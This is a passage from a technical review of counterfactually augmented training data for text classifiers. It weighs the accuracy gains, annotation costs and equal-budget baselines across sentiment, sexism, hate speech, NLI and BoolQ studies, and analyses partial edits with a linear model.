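Training with edits makes every classifier more accurate in the new domain and less accurate in its own. In the new domain, BERT gains 0.02 on sentiment, 0.10 on sexism and 0.03 on hate speech, but it loses 0.03 to 0.05 in the original domain. Some loss is unsurprising, since the model sees fewer original texts and using artifacts improves accuracy on the original test set. Logistic regression loses 0.20 on hate speech in the original domain, which is harder to accept.

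The gain for sexism comes from the sexist messages, the class that matters most. BERT's F1 score for them in the new domain rises from 0.42 to 0.62, which implies that its score for the other messages stays at about 0.70. Although the edits added only non-sexist texts, training on sexist messages rewritten to be non-sexist apparently helped BERT to recognise sexism in the new domain.

For hate speech, the edits close little of the gap between domains. Even with edits, BERT scores only 0.66 on the new dataset, compared with 0.93 on the dataset it was trained on. The two datasets may use different definitions of hate speech, which editing one of them could not correct.

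Sen and colleagues also tested changes that keep the label, replacing words with synonyms or names with other names. Training on CAD brought no clear benefit. Synonyms lowered BERT's macro-F1 for both sentiment and sexism by 0.04 when it was trained on CAD and by 0.06 when it was not. But for hate speech, the drop was 0.08 with CAD and only 0.02 without, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that models trained on CAD degrade no more than the others. The altered texts also came from the original domain, where models trained without CAD start with higher scores.

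### Contrast sets for newer models

Models with better pre-training lose much less accuracy on edited film reviews. After training on about 1,700 original reviews, accuracy fell between original and revised test reviews by 23.6 points for the Bi-LSTM, 5.2 for BERT and 1.9 for the RoBERTa-large model in *SALAD*. That leaves a very small gap for CAD to close in this task. In NLI, the same RoBERTa-large model's accuracy still fell from 87.5% to 69.9%.

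A contrast set from September 2026 gives an encouraging result for large language models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests whether classifiers can tell abuse of women from criticism of that abuse in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. In 72 of its pairs, both sentences contain the same slur, but one uses it against a woman and the other condemns that use. A rule that flags every slur gets exactly half of these sentences right. The best of five simple classifiers got 93% of the sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 82% of pairs.

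A frontier language model made no mistakes on any of the paper's measures, but the sentences come from templates, and Yadav and Bhardwaj present the score as an upper bound. The model would probably do worse on real comments.

Models are still somewhat unstable on harder questions. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) makes a series of small edits to logic problems and counts how often a model's answer changes. Most models' overall accuracy hardly changed, even though many of their individual answers did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, was very stable on one set of deduction problems but still changed its answers on AR-LSAT, a harder set taken from law school admission tests. This test measures stability, whereas a contrast set requires the model to change its answer when the correct answer changes.

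*MATH-Perturb* (2025) comes closer to a contrast set. Annotators took the hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competitions and changed each as little as possible so that it had a different answer. They made two versions of each problem, and the original method of solution still works in only one of them. A model that fails on that version may have memorised the original answer. If it fails on the other version, it may have memorised the method, or the new problem may be harder.

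Language models now write contrast sets too. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini to edit SNLI test pairs into 3,000 new ones, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. If an unchecked label is wrong, a better model could score lower because its correct answer is counted as an error.

### Training on edits in 2026

There is less evidence on whether current models still gain from training on counterfactual edits. In much of the recent work, a large model writes the edits and a small one learns from them. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on examples in six languages, with and without edits by three larger models. Adding the edits raised accuracy on English natural language inference (NLI) from 72.2% to 73.5–74.6%, depending on which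 model wrote them, but lowered it on Swahili from 59.0% to 55.2–57.7%.

Results for topic classification were also mixed, with gains of up to four points in English and losses of up to eight in Swahili. These scores move in steps of about one point, which suggests that the test set had only about a hundred sentences per language. Wang and colleagues blame flawed edits, many of which changed a model's prediction without changing the true label.

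*Macro* (2026) trains a language model to write better edits in several languages. Adding these edits to ordinary training data improved accuracy on two classification datasets, while adding directly generated edits lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible improvement. However, the tests used only original examples, and the earlier studies found most of their gains on other kinds of test data.

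*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) applies counterfactual revision to small language models that judge whether an answer meets a given criterion. For each judged answer, another model writes a version that should receive the opposite verdict, and an auditing model compares the two in both orders. The pair enters the training data only if the auditor reaches the same verdict both times. This guards against an auditor that favours whichever answer comes first, but the labels still depend on how a model interprets the criterion.

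## Edits compared with the same budget of ordinary examples

More training data usually helps whatever it contains, so a gain from counterfactually augmented data (CAD) means little without a suitable baseline. Three baselines are possible:

- the original examples alone, without their revisions
- the same number of ordinary examples
- as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy

Adding edits can improve accuracy over the original data alone but help less than adding the same number of ordinary examples. In the film review study by Kaushik and colleagues, adding the revisions to the 1,707 originals raised the SVM's accuracy on original reviews by 3.7 points. Training on 3,400 ordinary reviews instead raised it by 5.1 points, 1.4 points more than the edits did. Kaushik and colleagues did not compare the two at equal cost.

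### What the edits cost

Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778.14. In their pilot studies, workers spent about five minutes on each revised review and four on each revised NLI sentence, so they earned about $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for NLI sentences, both above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Revised and ordinary examples differ greatly in cost, even when the datasets are the same size. The original IMDb labels were free because they came from star ratings that reviewers had already given. At $0.65 each, the 1,707 revisions in the training set cost about $1,110, and the researchers actually spent about twice that because they bought two revisions of each review and kept one. They could have used thousands more ordinary reviews at no cost.

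The baseline closest to equal cost is BERT trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews. It did better on original reviews than BERT trained on the 3,414 originals and revisions, but worse on revised ones. Its accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp would be more informative, but on those datasets the researchers tested only models trained on about 3,400 reviews.

Labels are rarely free, but labelling a text takes less work than rewriting it. At the $0.15 the researchers paid per verification, $1,110 would buy about 7,400 labels. The actual number would be lower, because reading a whole review takes longer than checking a pair of sentences.

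For NLI, someone has to write the ordinary examples too, which makes the comparison fairer, but the price of an NLI edit is unclear. At $0.65 each, four revisions of each of 2,500 pairs would cost $6,500. Three checks of every revision, at $0.15 each, would add $4,500. The $11,000 total is more than the study's whole budget, even without the film reviews. Perhaps $0.65 covered two revisions, or $0.15 covered more than one check. The second explanation fits the reported times better, since two four-minute revisions for $0.65 would pay less than $5 an hour, and the researchers say that all workers earned more than the minimum wage.

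### A model of the cost ratio

Khashabi and colleagues asked how cheap edits have to be before they are worth buying. Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost r units, where r is the cost ratio. A group of c questions contains one original and c − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (c − 1)r. If the budget b pays for C such groups, then

b = (1 + (c − 1)r)C,

and the training set has cC questions. With a budget of 1,500 units and four questions per group, the formula gives these sizes:

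| Cost ratio r | Cost of one group | Number of groups | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

The same budget buys 1,500 unrelated questions at any ratio. At a ratio of 1/3, for example, it could instead buy 3,000 questions in 750 groups. Larger groups increase the total, but it can never exceed b/r, which is 4,500 at that ratio.

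The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on samples of their BoolQ data that fit this budget, with some smaller groups when they ran out of groups of four. They averaged each result over five random samples. They evaluated the models on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited for the contrast sets, 260 yes/no questions from the reading comprehension dataset MultiRC, and the original BoolQ test.

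Edits were worth buying at ratios up to 0.6. At 0.6, the paper's abstract reports gains of 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, but one of its figure captions reports gains of 3–5%. At 1/3, the gains were about 10% and 5%. The MultiRC gains are modest for a test of 260 questions, on which accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points.

When an edit cost as much as a new question (a ratio of 1), the two kinds of data worked about equally well. The researchers kept the total at 3,700 questions and raised the maximum group size from one to four, which cut the number of groups from 3,700 to 951. Accuracy hardly changed on two of the three tests, so several versions of one question taught the model about as much as the same number of unrelated questions. When edits were free and the number of groups stayed at 1,000, adding edits to each group kept improving accuracy.

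The researchers built the ordinary training set by drawing one question from each group, but they don't specify that it had to be the original. If some of these questions were edits, the experiment compared grouped edits with scattered ones, and the tie is weaker evidence about how edits compare with ordinary questions.

They also trained RoBERTa on the full datasets. The original BoolQ training set has 9,427 questions and the edited one has 9,727, so this comparison also uses training sets of nearly equal size. Accuracies are in percent.

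| Training data | Original BoolQ | MultiRC | Expert edits | Crowd workers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Edited BoolQ | 78.6 | 76.5 | 69.3 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.5 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 81.1 |

Models trained on the edited data scored 6.2 points higher on MultiRC than those trained on ordinary examples, but 7.5 points lower on the original test. They also scored slightly lower on the expert edits, where one would expect an advantage. Huang and colleagues summarise the BoolQ findings at equal cost as "similar to worse performance", which fits the original test but not MultiRC. Training on both datasets gave the best results on three of the four tests, but used twice as much data.

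### Whether edits are really cheaper

The edited BoolQ questions cost $0.20 each. Khashabi and colleagues didn't know what a new BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed that writing one "might cost" $0.60, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Their conclusion would hold at a lower price, since edits at $0.20 stay within the 0.6 threshold as long as a new question costs at least $0.33. But they assume that workers write new questions for a given passage. If a large collection of real questions already exists, edits may save little on writing costs.

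In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed a task similar to counterfactual editing. Their 19 professional annotators read a premise and produced one hypothesis for each of the three NLI labels. The text boxes were empty in the standard version, while in two others each box contained a sentence to edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise in every version, or a little over a minute per hypothesis, although the researchers had expected the supplied sentences to save time.

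Joshi and He cite this result as evidence that edits and new examples cost about the same to collect, and Huang and colleagues assume the same. The evidence is only indirect, because the annotators were turning a sentence into a hypothesis and could delete the text and start again. They didn't have to work out why an existing example had its label and then change the label by editing as few words as possible, which could well take longer.

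Prices from other NLI projects also suggest that edits are not cheap. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paid $0.30 for each new hypothesis about a Wikipedia sentence and $0.40 for each one about a news sentence. They aimed to pay $15 an hour, which implies 1.2 to 1.6 minutes per hypothesis.

| Work | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a film review (Kaushik and colleagues) | $0.65 | about 5 minutes |
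| Revising an NLI sentence (Kaushik and colleagues) | $0.65, possibly for two | about 4 minutes |
| Editing a BoolQ question (Khashabi and colleagues) | $0.20 | not given |
| Writing a new NLI hypothesis (Vania and colleagues) | $0.30–0.40 | 1.2–1.6 minutes, from the hourly rate |
| Writing or editing an NLI hypothesis (Bowman and colleagues) | not given | 1–1.3 minutes |

If an NLI edit cost $0.65, the cost ratio was between 1.6 and 2.2. If $0.65 paid for two edits, it was between 0.8 and 1.1. Both ranges are above the ratio of 0.6 at which edits were worth their cost for BoolQ. The comparison is rough because the projects used different workers, pay rates and texts. But SNLI's photo captions are simpler than news or Wikipedia sentences, so new hypotheses for them would probably cost less, which would raise the ratio further.

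Edits might be cheaper with other editors. Huang and colleagues note that most of the expert-written contrast sets took one to three minutes per example. The price falls further when a language model writes the text and people only check it. *WANLI* (2022) paid workers $0.12 for each machine-written NLI example they labelled and, if necessary, revised.

### What an equal-cost comparison looks like

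An experiment by Vania and colleagues shows how to compare two kinds of data at equal cost, although it didn't study counterfactual edits. They spent $1,791 on hypotheses written for news sentences, then the same amount on labels for pairs of similar sentences that a program had found. Labelling cost less than half as much per example, so the first training set had 2,734 examples and the second had 6,627. They did the same with Wikipedia sentences for $1,445.

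RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over nine test sets, was 56.6% with the written news examples and 52.8% with the larger automatic set. For Wikipedia, the averages were 53.6% and 53.8%, respectively. The automatic sets had more than twice as many examples but gave no clear advantage in either case, so the number of examples a budget produces isn't enough to judge how useful they are for training.

Nobody seems to have compared the NLI edits with ordinary examples bought on the same budget. If each revision cost $0.65, the 6,664 revisions in the training set cost about $4,330, enough to buy roughly 10,800 to 14,400 new hypotheses at Vania and colleagues' prices. The usual comparison with 8,300 ordinary examples in total would then favour the edits by giving them a larger budget. If $0.65 paid for two revisions, the money would buy 5,400 to 7,200 new hypotheses, and datasets of equal size would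 cost about the same.

Bowman and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal time, since each version of their dataset had 8,500 training examples and took about as long to write. Starting from a copy of the premise greatly reduced artifacts. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 40.4% on new examples of the same kind, compared with 57.9% when annotators had started with empty boxes. But the cleaner data was not better for training. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each NLI dataset and then fine-tuned it on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE language benchmark. Its average score was 72.2 with the standard data, 69.6 with edited premises and 70.3 with edited Wikipedia sentences. Without any NLI training, it scored 67.3.

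Bowman and colleagues conclude that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect of letting annotators write freely. Their study shows that removing artifacts from NLI data doesn't always improve a model's performance elsewhere, and can even coincide with a loss. It isn't a test of CAD, because their editors did not revise labelled examples.

### NLI edits against the same number of ordinary pairs

Huang and colleagues tested the human-edited NLI data directly. They trained RoBERTa-base on three datasets:

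- the 8,300 original and revised pairs
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs
- the 1,700 original pairs without their revisions

They drew five samples of the ordinary pairs so that one unusual sample wouldn't decide the result. Each round of training had 20 runs with randomly chosen settings. They then tested the models on MultiNLI, whose validation set has about 20,000 pairs from ten kinds of text, five of which do not appear in its training set.

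The median accuracy with the edits was better than with the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than with the same number of ordinary pairs. The result was similar on most of a collection of difficult test examples, apart from a failure on negation.

The researchers suggest that the edits add too little variety. They counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 originals and revisions | 1,700 originals |
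|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The set with edits has 71% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. The difference is larger per added example, with a revision adding about half as many new four-word sequences as an ordinary pair. Going from 1,700 originals to the full edited set adds about 21,000 sequences, or roughly three per revision. Going from 1,700 to 8,300 ordinary pairs would add nearly 39,000, or about six per pair.

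Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because an editor who follows the instructions leaves most of the words alone. Keeping those words fixed also makes the revisions useful for removing spurious correlations. Word sequences are only a crude measure of what a model can learn, and three training sets can't show that variety caused the difference in accuracy. The edited set did about as well as the ordinary one on MultiNLI, though it should have done worse if variety were all that mattered. Perhaps the contrast within each pair made up for the missing variety.

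### How the comparison changes with more data

Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of CAD and on the same amounts of ordinary data. For NLI, CAD gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, the accuracy of models trained on CAD levelled off, while models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs kept improving and overtook them.

Joshi and He explain this by the range of features each kind of data covers. New ordinary examples keep introducing new words and situations, while more edits may only repeat the same few kinds of change, so a model soon stops learning anything new from them. This would also explain why Joshi and He found an advantage for CAD with 1,400 examples while Huang and colleagues found none with 8,300.

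The balance depends on the model too. On MultiNLI, the mean accuracies over five runs were as follows, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 59.7 ± 0.3 | 73.8 ± 1.2 |
| CAD | 60.2 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 1.1 |

BERT's half-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but RoBERTa's loss of 3.8 points is much harder to attribute to chance. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pre-training needs edits less because it can already learn from the few ordinary examples that contradict a spurious correlation. That is plausible, but two models are little evidence for a general trend.

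When Joshi and He trained a model on BoolQ and tested it on MultiRC, CAD and ordinary questions gave similar scores with about 1,000 training examples, and adding more CAD lowered the score. This is hard to reconcile with the full-data result from Khashabi and colleagues, in which RoBERTa scored 6.2 points higher on MultiRC after training on edited questions. Joshi and He measured F1 instead of accuracy because the test has unequal numbers of yes and no answers, but that seems unlikely to turn a gain of this size into a loss. They suspect that their model overfitted to the kinds of edit in the data.

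A budget can also be split between edits and new examples. In another experiment, Joshi and He replaced 700 of 7,000 ordinary SNLI pairs with edits of a single type. Accuracy on a test set of originals and edits of all types rose from 71.4% to between 72.9% and 73.4%, depending on the type. The gain is small, and the edits in the test set give an advantage to models trained on edits.

*Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* reports a similar pattern with machine-made edits. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. In the 2024 study, counterfactual examples gave a statistically significant advantage when there were few labels, but the advantage began to decline after about 70 labelled examples. The researchers suggest that the model may then overfit to peculiarities of the generated texts.

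### Baselines in newer studies

Several newer studies of generated edits use only the original examples as a baseline. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 originals and their edits with BERT trained on the same 500 originals alone. *Macro* also compares the original training data with a larger set that includes edits.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) does the same for judging the opinion a text expresses about one aspect of something, such as the food at a restaurant. Adding edits raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test and from 62.8% to 74.6% on counterfactual test pairs. Three other ways of generating edits gave between 86.8% and 87.6% on the ordinary test, so adding edited text was not enough by itself to produce the gain. But without a model trained on additional ordinary examples, we can't tell whether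 the better edits helped more than new ordinary examples would have.

This baseline is the right one when no more ordinary examples are available. Khashabi and colleagues cite languages with few resources and systems with little data from real users. An editor can still write several versions of each existing text, so it is useful to know whether these versions help at all. The baseline is a much weaker test for English NLI, which already has hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples.

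### Do the sentiment and NLI results conflict?

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) improved sentiment classifiers in new domains but gave no advantage on MultiNLI. Both experiments compared CAD with the same number of ordinary examples, so the baseline doesn't explain the different results, though the experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | Sentiment (Kaushik and colleagues) | NLI (Huang and colleagues) |
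|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT and four older or simpler models | RoBERTa-base |
| Training examples | about 3,400 | about 8,300 |
| Revisions per original | 1 | 4 |
| Tests in new domains | Amazon, Twitter, Yelp | MultiNLI |
| Result | BERT gains 3.6 to 5.1 points | no gain |

The choice of model can explain only part of the difference. BERT had gained several points on every new sentiment test, but in Joshi and He's experiment it gained almost nothing from the NLI edits. The task, or something about how the researchers built the two datasets, must also matter.

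One explanation is that the tasks differ. Opinion words such as "excellent" and "awful" carry over from films to other products, as Kaushik and colleagues point out in their later paper, but in NLI the deciding words change from one pair to the next. Learning that "indoors" contradicts "on the soccer field" helps little with a government report, so a model may need to see many more situations.

The number of revisions per original could matter just as much. Half of the sentiment training reviews were written independently, but only a fifth of the NLI pairs were, so the ordinary baseline had twice as many independent examples as the revised set in sentiment analysis and five times as many in NLI. Joshi and He's 1,400-example NLI set had one revision per original, like the sentiment data, and CAD beat ordinary examples there. That set was also much smaller, so the result doesn't separate the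 two explanations. A clearer test would be to train the same model on NLI sets of equal size with one, two and four revisions per original.

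## What happens to features the editors leave unchanged

In Joshi and He's example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", now appears once under each label. A naive Bayes classifier trained on this pair would give those words a weight of zero.

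CAD is supposed to do this to "horror" in a film review. But "two" is a causal feature here, since changing it to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. The counting argument doesn't distinguish between a word that doesn't matter and a word the editor left unchanged because one edit was enough. Fan and colleagues call the result "myopia", because the model attends only to the causal features that the editors changed.

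### The linear model with incomplete edits

Joshi and He's linear model, described earlier, can show when this does more harm than good. The label y is again +1 or −1. Split the causal features into x₁, which editors change, and x₂, which they leave alone, and add a spurious feature x₃:

x₁ = m₁y + u₁

x₂ = m₂y + u₂

x₃ = y + u₃

The u terms are independent noise with variance 1, and m₁² + m₂² = 1. In the example, x₁ could be the verb and x₂ the number of children. Let a = m₁², the edited feature's share of the causal information.

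Because x₂ stays the same while the label flips, its covariance with the label cancels, just as it does for x₃. Least squares then gives these weights:

| Training data | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | m₁/3 | m₂/3 | 1/3 |
| Originals and complete edits | m₁/2 | m₂/2 | 0 |
| Originals and edits to x₁ only | m₁/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

Training on complete edits, which change every causal feature, produces the robust model, which uses all the causal features and nothing else. Training on partial edits also removes the model's reliance on the spurious feature, but the model no longer uses x₂, a causal feature the editors left unchanged.

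To compare the two, Joshi and He imagine a new domain in which x₃ is pure noise. They define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the robust model's. For the model trained on originals only, the difference is (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/6 − x₃/3. The average square of m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ is 2, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6. For the model trained on partial edits, the difference is (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/2 − m₁x₁/(1 + a), and its average square is

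1/2 + a/(1 + a) − 2a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

This is greater than 1/6 when a is less than 0.5, so in this domain, partial edits are worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the causal information.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6 or about 0.767, but the proof in their appendix contains an error. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent once the label is known, but both depend on the label, so the average of their product is m₁m₂. The proof includes this product when squaring the robust model's output but sets it to zero in the last term above, so that term becomes −a instead of −2a/(1 + a).

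| Edited share a | Error | Error by the published formula | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 78.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |

The last column provides a check that doesn't use the disputed term, because it is calculated from the weights alone. It also shows that the two models are equal when a = 0.5. So does the cosine similarity that Fan and colleagues use to compare a model's weights with the ideal ones, which is √0.5 without edits and √a with partial edits. Joshi and He are right that incomplete edits can do harm, but the edits have to be less complete than they claim before this happens.

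The threshold also depends on the strength of the spurious feature. If its mean has squared size s instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + s). When s = 0.25, edits must cover 80% of the causal information to be worthwhile, because removing such a weak feature helps little.

The results also depend on the new domain. If the spurious correlation reversed there, the model trained only on originals would classify 50% of texts correctly, while even edits with a = 0.25 would give 69.1%. If the correlation held, the originals-only model would reach 92.1%. Nobody can measure a for a real dataset. Kaushik and colleagues also concede that their own linear model differs from real text, and the same limitation applies here.

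### When editors choose different features

The model assumes that every editor changes the same feature, but the two people who revised each film review mostly changed different places. Suppose that editors change a causal feature in a share q of the pairs. The originals then contribute a covariance of m with the label, and the revisions contribute m where the feature was edited and −m where it was not. The average is

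[m + qm − (1 − q)m] / 2 = qm.

A spurious feature loses all its covariance with the label if no editor changes it. If a quarter of the editors change the number of children, that number keeps a quarter of its covariance with the label.

Accuracy in a new domain can be much higher when editors differ in which feature they change. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equally informative, and that half of the editors change only x₁ while the other half change only x₂. Least squares gives each feature a weight of about 0.26, compared with 0.35 for complete edits, and gives the spurious feature a small negative weight of −0.09. This model would classify 83.4% of texts correctly in the new domain. If all the editors had changed only x₁, the figure would be 76.0% with the same number of edits.

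Low agreement between editors may therefore be an advantage, but workers who are paid per edit may settle on one or two easy changes.

### Training on one edit type and testing on another

Joshi and He looked for this effect in real data. They used rules to sort the edits by grammatical form, because the causal features of a text are hard to list. The counts below include both the original and the revised texts.

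| Edit type | What changes | Example | NLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negating word | "is not fetching anything" | 200 | 683 |
| Number | A word for a quantity | "many" → "three" children | 344 | 414 |
| Word replacement | A few words, keeping their parts of speech | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | Only additions | "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Only removals | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 | 44 |
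| Phrase replacement | A short phrase, keeping the structure around it | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

For NLI, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type, then tested it on pairs of every type. The baseline was trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five random seeds.

| Trained on | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Number | Negation | Deletion |
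|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacement | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacement | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but only 67.8% on word replacements, 7.4 points below a model trained on ordinary data. On negation it scored more than 14 points below the ordinary-data model, although the negation test set has only 80 examples. Training on insertions did help with deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion with the original and the revision swapped.

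Phrase replacement is the exception. Models trained on it beat the baseline on three of the six types. Joshi and He suggest this is because the category is broad enough to cover others, such as word replacement. Oddly, these models did slightly worse than the baseline on phrase replacement itself.

The five seeds changed only the model's random starting point, not the training examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, the pattern was much weaker. The next table shows how many points each model in the repeated experiment scored above or below a model trained on ordinary SNLI data.

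| Trained on | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | +6.8 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Insertion | −4.0 | +7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Phrase replacement | +2.2 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

Training on word replacements had looked harmful for five of the six types, but here it helps with all of them. The first sample of ordinary data seems to have been lucky, since the baseline's accuracy on number changes fell from 74.4% to 69.1% when averaged over several samples. Joshi and He say most of the trends hold across samples. Models still do best on the type they were trained on, again except for phrase replacement. But the stronger claim, that training on one type of edit makes a model worse at other types than training on ordinary data does, now rests mainly on the results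 for insertions.

Even the insertion result depends on how much of the training set consists of edits. When only 700 of the 7,000 examples were edits, no model fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any type. Joshi and He think that the ordinary examples keep the model from overfitting to one kind of edit. This is consistent with the linear model, in which a feature that nobody edits predicts the label in 6,300 examples and the opposite label in 700, and so keeps 80% of its covariance, even if it is spurious.

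### Mixed results on BoolQ

For BoolQ, models trained only on edited questions did no better than guessing. Joshi and He therefore replaced only 683 of the 9,427 questions in the original training set with edits of one type.

| Trained on | Word replacement | Negation | Phrase replacement | Number | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BoolQ | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Word replacement | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
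| Negation | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Phrase replacement | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Training on most of these types of edit also improved results on other types, often by a lot. Training on word replacements even gave better results on phrase replacements than training on phrase replacements did. Only training on negation did harm, lowering accuracy on word and phrase replacements by two or three points.

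The small share of edits may explain why the harm was so small. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because Khashabi and colleagues' workers had written these questions to lower such a model's confidence, so any training on similar questions might help, whatever the edit type.

Grammatical types are only a rough substitute for causal features. Changing "swimming" to "running" and changing "boy" to "girl" both replace a word, but they change different facts. An editor could also change a single fact, such as the number of children, by replacing a word, inserting one or rewriting a phrase. A model that fails on an unseen type may have missed a feature, or it may have learned the feature in only one grammatical form.

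### More edit types at a fixed size

If unedited features are the problem, more varied edits should help in new domains. Joshi and He started with a training set of 700 original examples and 700 revised by insertion, then added one edit type at a time while keeping the total at 1,400. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of edit types increased. With all types included, it was higher than with the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, but this advantage did not hold with larger training sets.

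This is the most direct evidence that variety matters, because the amount of data stayed the same. But the sequence began with insertions, which had transferred worst to other types, so adding almost anything else might have helped. Repeating the experiment in different orders would show how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from having fewer insertions.

### Words and sentence structure

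Fan and colleagues looked for signs of myopia in sentiment analysis by reading the errors that RoBERTa made on SST-2. The model trained on CAD had more trouble with complicated sentences. For example, one critic calls a film predictable, but adds that "it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on originals labeled this positive with 99% confidence, while the model trained on CAD labeled it negative with 52% confidence.

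One proposed explanation is that editors asked for small changes replace words and rarely rebuild sentences, so a model can learn that "predictable" is bad without learning how "but" changes its effect. This is plausible, but it rests on a few selected sentences, and the effect on accuracy was small. CAD lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 86.4% to 85.5% but raised it on Amazon and Yelp. In *SALAD*, by contrast, human edits helped on SST-2.

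Fan and colleagues also argue that myopia explains why CAD works better for sentiment than for NLI. A simple task has few causal features, so the edits cover most of them, while a harder task has many. Counts of the edits offer some support for this explanation in the case of sentiment. According to *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, 98% of the revised film reviews change an opinion word, 75% change a negation and 39% change a hedge such as "perhaps". The shares add up to more than 100% because editors made several kinds of change in the same long review. In the linear model, this broad coverage of causal features corresponds to a higher value of a.

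### Edits to the concept and general devices

The same study also divides edits by meaning instead of grammar. Some edits directly change the concept behind the label, by replacing the gendered word in a sexist message, the opinion word in a review or the name of a group in a hateful message. For example, one edit changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". Other edits use general devices, such as negation or sarcasm, that could flip the label in many tasks. The researchers sorted the edits automatically with word lists, and 89 of the 100 pairs they checked were sorted correctly.

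They then trained BERT with concept-directed edits only, general edits only, or equal numbers of both, and tested it in a new domain. Edits made up 10% to 20% of each training set. Concept-directed edits worked best for sexism, especially when they made up more of the training set, while the equal mix worked best for hate speech. General edits alone gave inconsistent results. They could not run the comparison for sentiment because almost every revised review changes an opinion word.

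A model can be more accurate in a new domain and still flag more harmless messages, so the sexism result may be weaker evidence against variety than it seems. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested similar models on messages that mention gender or a social group, some of them harmless. On messages from a new domain, training on CAD cut the share of sexist messages that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless messages that BERT flagged as sexist from 16% to 37%.

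One would expect this if editors change the gendered word and leave its context alone. Whether a message about women is sexist depends on what it says about them, but a model trained on enough such edits learns to treat the word "women" itself as evidence of sexism. This error could silence people who describe abuse they have received.

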